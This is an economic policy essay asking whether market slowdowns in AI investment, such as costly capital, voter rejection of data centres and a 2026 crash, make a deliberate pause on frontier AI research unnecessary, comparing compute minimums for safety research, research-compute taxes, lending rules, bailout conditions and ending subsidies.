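Safety research looks easy to cut because most of it earns nothing this year. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 4% of its compute for research such as safety and 21% to serve customers. If it sold that 4% instead, it could serve about a fifth more customers. Moving the same compute to capabilities research would speed up the search for new methods by only about 3%, according to Greenblatt's formula. A company that is short of cash therefore has a much stronger reason to cut safety research than one that only wants to go faster.

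Technology companies cut related work on problems such as bias and misuse when they reduced costs in 2022 and 2023. Twitter dismissed nearly all of its ethical AI team when it laid off half its staff in November 2022. Microsoft disbanded its ethics and society team early in 2023, while cutting 10,000 jobs, though it kept a separate office for responsible AI. Both companies also cut other staff, so these cases show that such teams are vulnerable in hard times, but not that they are always cut first.

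Safety research can also run short of resources when money is plentiful. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured to a new team that would study how to control superintelligence. OpenAI dissolved the team the following May. Jan Leike, who had led it, said it had been "struggling for compute". OpenAI had little difficulty raising money at the time, so competition for chips inside the company probably hurt the team more than any lack of funds.

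Some safety work should continue when money is tight, because companies need to stop misuse and keep their models contained to keep their customers. OpenAI's break-ins made the consequences of failure obvious. Companies have less commercial reason to protect long-term research into giving AI the right goals. Capabilities research doesn't earn money immediately either, so a company might cut both. Safety research would then progress more slowly, but the danger would also grow more slowly.

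A legal minimum for the share of compute used for safety would stop a company from making all its cuts there. Lifland and colleagues would start at about 5%, low enough that little would be lost if companies misused all of it, and raise it to perhaps 25% once the rules were working. A 5% minimum would hardly change the company in Larsen and Dean's example, which already uses almost that much for safety, but a 25% minimum would give its safety researchers about six times as much compute.

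The company could also meet the minimum by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits, which would help researchers who had lost their funding. For work done inside the company, the main difficulty is the duty to publish. A company won't test its newest methods if publication would reveal them, so its safety research may study systems unlike those it is building. Lifland and colleagues would therefore allow approved exceptions, for instance for code that reveals a model's design, and let researchers ask auditors for further exceptions.

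Reserving a minimum share of compute for safety research keeps that research from being cut first, but it can still shrink with the company's total. If a company lost a third of its chips, its safety researchers could lose a third of theirs. The rule also wouldn't fund their salaries, and a company that had dismissed them could meet its quota by running large, pointless experiments. Giving up a quarter of its compute would be much harder for a developer that needs every sale than for one backed by a hyperscaler's profits, so a strict minimum introduced during a slump could force the weakest developers to stop competing.

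## Whether market slowdowns make a pause policy unnecessary

If lenders and voters are already slowing the construction of data centres, governments might be able to leave AI companies alone. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Capital for AI has become more expensive.
2. Expensive capital slows frontier capabilities by an amount that matters.
3. The time gained makes AI safer.
4. A deliberate policy would add little, or would cost more than it was worth.

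Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank and chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), holds views close to the first three premises. He is glad of anything that gives society more time to introduce AI carefully, according to interest.co.nz's *The silver lining of a data-center slowdown* (2026). But he does not oppose regulation, and wrote in *A Cold Shower for the AI Mania* (2026) that rogue AI might prompt "a sorely needed dialogue among major powers". Anyone who uses his case to argue against a pause policy therefore needs other support for the fourth premise.

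### Why capital became expensive

Capital has become more expensive, and this matters more than it would have a few years ago because even the richest companies now have to raise some of their money at market rates. Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet together increased their capital expenditure from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. Brookings projects that in 2026 this spending will exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time.

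Voters have also made data centres harder to finance. *The great data centre slowdown has begun* (Khanna, 2026) reports that on 3 November, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures on data centres and rejected the data centres in 40 of them. Democrats who had promised to pause or restrain data centres won the governors' races in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. MacCarthy and Klaus cite an estimate that 41% of planned US capacity is in states that back a pause. Lenders who fear that a town will block a project charge more for the loan or refuse it.

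But high interest rates don't always mean that companies are borrowing less. Rates rise when savers become less willing to lend, which reduces borrowing, but they also rise when companies want to borrow more, and then borrowing goes up. Krugman (2026), in *AI Versus Everything Else*, considers the AI boom the main cause of the rise in long-term rates. If he is right, a ten-year yield of 5% largely reflects how much companies are investing in AI, and is poor evidence of a slowdown. The neoclouds are different, because some lenders did stop lending to them.

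### Whether scarcity would end the race

By the earlier estimate, a modest funding squeeze would delay frontier models by only one to two and a half months for every year it lasted. Anyone who argues that market slowdowns make a pause policy unnecessary needs a reason to expect longer delays.

In May, Rajan suggested that if construction stalls, companies that already have chips might spend less compute on training better models. Compute would be scarce, so they could earn more by renting out their chips or serving customers, and Rajan thinks training better models gives them "only fleeting advantages". MacCarthy and Klaus make a similar argument. They see OpenAI and Anthropic as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each spends enormous sums on training because the other does, and they expect expensive compute to ease this pressure. They also note that Anthropic's largest and most expensive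 model, Fable 5, has levelled off at about 11% of revenue from the company's tools, so most customers evidently manage with something cheaper.

AI companies can increase sales by moving compute from research to customers, which would slow AI progress. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research and 21% on customers. If it moved a third of the research compute to customers, it could double its sales. By Greenblatt's formula, new methods would then arrive about 17% more slowly, and overall progress would slow by about 9% if training compute kept growing fourfold a year. The pursuit of sales could therefore slow progress mildly, even if no one set out to slow it.

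Whether a market slowdown makes a pause policy unnecessary depends on how much companies expect to gain from the AI race. Suppose a company values winning at $1 trillion and believes that another $50 billion of training compute would raise its chance of winning by ten percentage points. That compute is worth $100 billion to the company on average, so its price would have to double before the company stopped buying it. By comparison, the rise in yields on safe assets during 2026 increased the yearly cost of chips by about 2%.

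Rajan doubts that winning the AI race would give a company a lasting advantage. He argues that even if a model did become self-improving, competitors could catch up, for instance by hiring the people who built it. A company that agreed with him would race less, but the leading companies don't seem to agree. *Was für eine Atempause beim Bau von Rechenzentren spricht* (Tageblatt, 2026), the German version of his November article, describes AI labs using recursive self-improvement techniques to make their unreleased models better at research. A model that few customers would pay for can still be worth training if it speeds up the company's own work.

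Expensive capital would matter much more in a long slump that reduced frontier developers' revenue as well as their funding. If compute stopped growing, progress might slow by 44% or more. The November 2026 crash had not led to anything like that by early December.

### Who gets the extra time

Rajan mostly wants society to have time to adapt. If AI rolled out more slowly, companies could look for uses that help workers instead of replacing them, and governments and workers could adjust. In another article, Rajan hoped for a "Goldilocks scenario" in which AI spreads slowly enough for people to learn to work with it.

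This is a good reason to welcome a slower rollout, but ordinary companies are already slow to adopt AI, as Rajan himself points out. He contrasts AI that can solve a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, with his bank's chatbot, which can't reliably sort out a money transfer. A shortage of data centres would make a better chatbot more expensive for the bank long before it left Anthropic without chips for research. As a result, the gap between the AI that leading labs have and the AI everyone else is used to could grow.

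Slower adoption also has a downside for safety. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* objects to moratoriums on data centres partly because they delay the spread of weaker AI, and that spread gives institutions a chance to find their own weak points before more dangerous systems arrive. The same objection applies when lenders stop construction.

Extra time reduces the risk of losing control of AI only if somebody uses it to work on that risk. A slump doesn't require any company to study its models, and a company short of cash has reasons to cut safety research. Lawmakers could still use the time. Democrats plan legislation on AI systems and data centres when they take control of Congress in January, according to Reuters reporting cited in EconoTimes' *IMF Chief Says Central Banks Must Weigh an AI Growth Slowdown* (2026). If that legislation made AI safer, the slowdown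 would have helped by giving Congress time to write a policy, which would not show that a policy is unnecessary.

### What a deliberate policy would add

The best argument for relying on the market to slow AI is that nobody has to run the slowdown. No agency has to define capabilities research or send inspectors, and no president gains a power that they could use against a company they dislike. The essay on slowing AI takes this last worry seriously, and compares the power to slow AI to a hammer that governments would use even when another tool was better. Pause proposals are also often vague. An article published by NUS, the National University of Singapore, criticises Anthropic for calling for a slowdown without saying what alignment research would have to achieve, or who would verify it, before development could resume.

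A market slowdown might also cost little. MacCarthy and Klaus quote the analyst Paul Kedrosky, who thinks the backlash against data centres might save AI companies "from themselves". They imagine an industry that plans 1,000 data centres when it can support only 100. Cancelling the other 900 would spare investors a large loss. But cancelling data centres that nobody would have used hardly delays AI, so the market slowdowns that cost the least also gain the least time.

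In October, the IMF estimated that a sharp pullback in AI investment could leave world output 1.1% lower and US output 1.8% lower by 2028. The research firm Capital Economics is less pessimistic. It expects slower US growth but probably no recession, provided demand for AI services holds up, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026).

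A limit on research compute would let construction and sales continue, but it would still have an economic cost. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, used the Fed's economic model to estimate the boom's effect on the US economy. Data-centre construction alone has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because the country imports most of the equipment. Adding the rise in share prices brings the total to about 0.6%. If a research limit caused AI shares to collapse, the economy could therefore lose about half of that gain even if construction continued.

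The table uses estimates from earlier sections to compare a modest market slowdown with a 20% limit on the share of compute that companies may use for capabilities research.

| | Market slowdown | Limit on research compute |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | None. Investors want to avoid losses | To slow the research that improves frontier models |
| Size | Progress 9–21% slower | Progress 28–44% slower |
| Timing | Takes a year or more to affect most training | Affects experiments as soon as it takes effect |
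| Response to new evidence | Investors react to expected profit | Regulators can tighten or relax it if they notice the evidence in time |
| Ease of reversal | Lending can recover in weeks, but construction takes years | Lawmakers can lift it at once, with a risk of a sudden jump |

No government has tried the limit, so this comparison sets a real market against a policy that is assumed to work as intended. The pauses companies have carried out lasted only weeks. Someone who expects a real policy to be late, full of loopholes and captured by the companies it regulates could reasonably prefer the market, but would have to accept a smaller slowdown at a time nobody chose.

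### The Fed has only one interest rate

Higher interest rates are also a clumsy way to slow AI. Pingle made this point by remarking that the Fed almost needs two interest rates. In 董's account, one would be for the AI boom and the stock-market wealth it creates.

Higher interest rates raise mortgage payments much more than they raise the cost of owning AI chips. By the annuity formula, if the cost of capital rises from 6% to 8%, the annual earnings needed to cover the cost of a chip that lasts five years rise by 5.5%, while the yearly payment on a thirty-year mortgage rises by 22%. Making chips 50% more expensive to own would take a rate of about 23%, which would more than triple mortgage payments.

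After the Fed began raising rates in 2022, developers quickly cut back on new offices but kept building data centres, as Apollo's *Monetary Policy Transmission Mechanism Not Working for Data Centers* describes. In 2026, Krugman finds that AI spending is crowding out other investment, including housing and factories. During the technology boom of the 1990s, other investment rose too, which Krugman mostly credits to large inflows of foreign money. He doesn't see such inflows this time.

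The law directs the Federal Reserve to pursue stable prices and high employment, not AI safety. If an AI slump threatened jobs, the Fed would have a reason to cut interest rates, however dangerous the newest models were. Kristalina Georgieva, who runs the IMF, said in November that central banks would have to take any slowdown in AI-driven growth into account as they fight inflation. Central banks could therefore end a market slowdown while pursuing their usual economic goals.

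People outside the Fed disagree about what it should do. CSIS's *The Greenspan Lesson for the AI Race* urges it not to stifle AI investment, arguing that the United States has to borrow trillions of dollars to stay ahead of China. Yeva Nersisyan and L. Randall Wray, in Levy Economics Institute's *If at First You Don't Succeed, Try, Try Again* (2026), think rate rises can't fix inflation from wars and tariffs, and are more likely to cause a financial crash. Neither considers how much delay would be good for AI safety.

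### Why money could return as danger rises

An investor who thinks AI will transform the economy but might kill everyone still has good reason to buy AI shares. Extinction would make bonds and houses worthless too, so the risk of it is no reason to prefer them to AI shares. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) recalls that people worried about AI risk have mostly given him optimistic investment advice, such as "buy Nvidia". They invest based on the rapid progress they expect and recommend policies based on their fear of extinction.

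If a company trained a model that could do most AI research, safety researchers might want to stop and study it, while lenders might offer the company more money because it seemed about to pull ahead. Funding can recover within weeks, as AI borrowing did after the September lull.

Investors consider dangers that could cost a company money, such as lawsuits or lost customers. But shareholders can lose only what they have invested. If a company worth $1.5 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, its shareholders would bear at most 15% of the loss. The share of a possible disaster that affects the price of capital therefore shrinks as the disaster gets worse.

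### How the threat of a pause slows investment

Part of the market slowdown may exist only because investors expect governments to act. EconoTimes reported that Reuters linked the fall in technology shares on 5 November to fears that the Democrats' victory would bring closer scrutiny of AI and slower data-centre construction. MacCarthy and Klaus blame overinvestment, which could also have contributed.

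A small chance of a pause can matter a lot to investors. Let h be the yearly chance of a pause, L the share of a company's value that a pause would destroy, and r the return investors would otherwise require. To compensate for the risk, the return in a year without a pause has to be

r′ = (1 + r) / (1 − hL) − 1

McCluskey estimated that a two-year pause would cut the value of frontier AI companies by 69% and of hyperscalers by 34%. If investors would require a 6% return without the risk of a pause, a 2% yearly chance of one raises the required return to about 7.5% for a frontier company and 6.7% for a hyperscaler. For comparison, the ten-year Treasury yield rose by about 0.85 percentage points between January and early December 2026.

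Since investors are cautious partly because a government might limit AI research, their caution can't replace such a policy. If a government promised never to impose limits, the extra return investors demand for that risk would disappear and capital would become cheaper.

The threat of a limit could also speed up AI training for a while, because a company that expects a limit on new training next year has a reason to train as much as it can this year. Lawmakers could weaken that incentive by applying the limit to research compute from the date they propose it, or by making clear that models rushed to completion will get no exemption.

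### What a crash would do to politics

Companies in trouble have less money for lobbying and less credibility when they ask to regulate themselves. In the United States, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which tightened the rules on company accounts, became law in July 2002, five weeks after WorldCom admitted accounting fraud. Almost every member of Congress voted for it. In 2009, when General Motors and Chrysler depended on government money, carmakers accepted stricter fuel-economy standards and agreed to drop lawsuits against similar rules.

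After a crash, voters and politicians might care more about jobs than about AI safety. Democrats already face the problem of lowering power bills without stalling the AI investment that supports the economy (Gioino, 2026, *Voters want relief from rising power bills*). A slump would make that harder, and politicians might relax the rules for data centres to restart construction.

Governments might also rescue the AI industry. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief suggested that a government guarantee could help pay for chips, then said the company wasn't seeking one. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a bailout, arguing that other companies would replace any that failed. A bailout would be harder to rule out if the whole industry were failing, because the largest US banks have almost $1 trillion of exposure to it. Columbia Business School's *The data center dilemma*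 warns that the United States could "be in a recession" without data centres, but also that they threaten the financial system. The US government has already shown that it will support companies it considers strategic, by buying about a tenth of the struggling chipmaker Intel in August 2025.

A government rescue could end a market slowdown almost immediately. In October, investors wanted a 15% yield on CoreWeave's bonds. With a federal guarantee, a company like CoreWeave could borrow at close to the government's rate. The public would then be paying to restart compute growth, perhaps just as AI was becoming more dangerous.

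As a condition of its help, the government could require rescued companies to register their chips, admit inspectors and limit their research compute, and a company facing bankruptcy could hardly refuse. But if the government took shares in return, it would profit when the companies grew, which would give it a reason to relax the limits. It also couldn't use a rescue to impose these conditions on a company like Microsoft, which probably wouldn't need one.

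### Preparing while chips are idle

A slump would be a good time to prepare for later limits. Installing monitoring equipment means taking chips out of service. At a 6% cost of capital, a million chips that cost $30,000 each have to earn about $137 million a week, so a week's interruption is expensive when every chip is in use but costs almost nothing when the chips have no customers. Auditors and engineers would also be easier to hire, and bankruptcy courts could require buyers to register the chips they acquire.

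Governments don't usually use quiet periods this way, because a danger seems less urgent when the industry is shrinking. Preparing would be useful even to people who oppose a pause now, since they might change their minds after the recovery, when installing the equipment would be expensive again.

### Taxing research compute

Governments have options between waiting for the market and ordering a halt. One is the tax on R&D compute from the essay on slowing AI. It would apply only above a threshold, so small developers would pay nothing. A company could earn a higher cap on its research by showing that it can manage faster progress safely. The government could introduce a weak tax early and raise it if the danger grew.

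This tax would directly slow algorithmic progress. If it doubled the price of research compute, a company with a fixed research budget could afford half as much, and its methods would improve about 27% more slowly by Greenblatt's formula. But at its third-quarter pace, Anthropic's revenue would double in under six months, so the company could soon pay the tax and buy as much research compute as before, unless the tax rate kept rising.

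Companies would also try to avoid the tax by calling research something else. Inspectors could roughly check a company's research compute by subtracting the compute used for customers from its total. The essay suggests counting any computing the company controls that produces results useful to its R&D, including synthetic training data. A company might still split into smaller ones to stay under the threshold, so the law would have to treat related companies as one.

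A tax on every token a model produces for a customer would slow research only indirectly, by reducing revenue. To address job losses, the essay favors a tax on AI use that rises with the model's capability. Even that tax would have a limited effect, because companies could switch to open-weight models that they run themselves.

### Stricter rules for lenders

Rules for lenders would mainly protect the financial system. Much of the lending now goes through leases, joint ventures and companies set up for a single project. Brookings warns that these arrangements increase debt and hide some of what companies may have to pay. Joao Gomes raises a similar concern about what the central bank can see in *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom* (Gomes, 2026). Neither proposes slowing AI research. Their concerns point first to better disclosure, so that regulators know who would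 lose money in a crash.

A stricter rule could make banks fund more of each data-centre loan with their shareholders' money, called capital. Suppose capital costs a bank 10% a year and its other funding costs 4%. Raising the capital required from 10% to 20% of the loan would then add 0.6 percentage points to the bank's annual cost of funding it. If the bank passed all of that on to a developer who had been paying 6% interest, buildings would have to earn about 5% more each year and chips under 2% more.

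If regulators tightened the rules on bank loans for data centres, some borrowers would turn to other lenders. In 2013, US regulators told banks to be more careful about lending to companies with heavy debts. Banks made fewer of these loans, but other lenders took over part of the business, some of them with money borrowed from banks. Rules for data-centre loans would therefore need to cover investment funds and private lenders as well as banks.

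Lending rules would hardly affect algorithmic progress, at least for several years. A neocloud would have trouble paying for its next building, but researchers at Google could keep working on chips it had already bought. The rules could still help indirectly, because governments would be under less pressure to rescue the industry if banks had less to lose from an AI crash.

### Ending subsidies

Krugman argues that US taxpayers are in effect subsidising the data-centre boom, especially through the tax changes in President Trump's One Big Beautiful Bill of 2025. The law lets a company deduct the full price of its chips from taxable profit in the first year. At a 21% tax rate and a 6% cost of capital, a company that had to spread the deduction evenly over five years would need its chips to earn about 4% more before tax. That is about twice the effect of the rise in yields during 2026.

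Many states also exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. In February 2026, Illinois governor JB Pritzker proposed suspending the state's tax incentives for new data centres for two years. The law professor Aziz Huq goes further in *An Effective AI Pushback Has to Go Beyond the Local* (Jacobin, 2026). He argues that states and towns can act while federal action is blocked, and he wants states to make technology companies bear the social costs of their speculative investments.

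Ending these subsidies would make chips slightly more expensive, whether a company used them for research or for customers. It would slow algorithmic progress only a little, and would matter least to AI developers that don't yet make a profit, since a tax deduction is worth little to them. The stronger reason to end the subsidies is fairness to other borrowers. Homebuyers already pay higher mortgage rates because of the AI boom, and they shouldn't also have to subsidize the chips.
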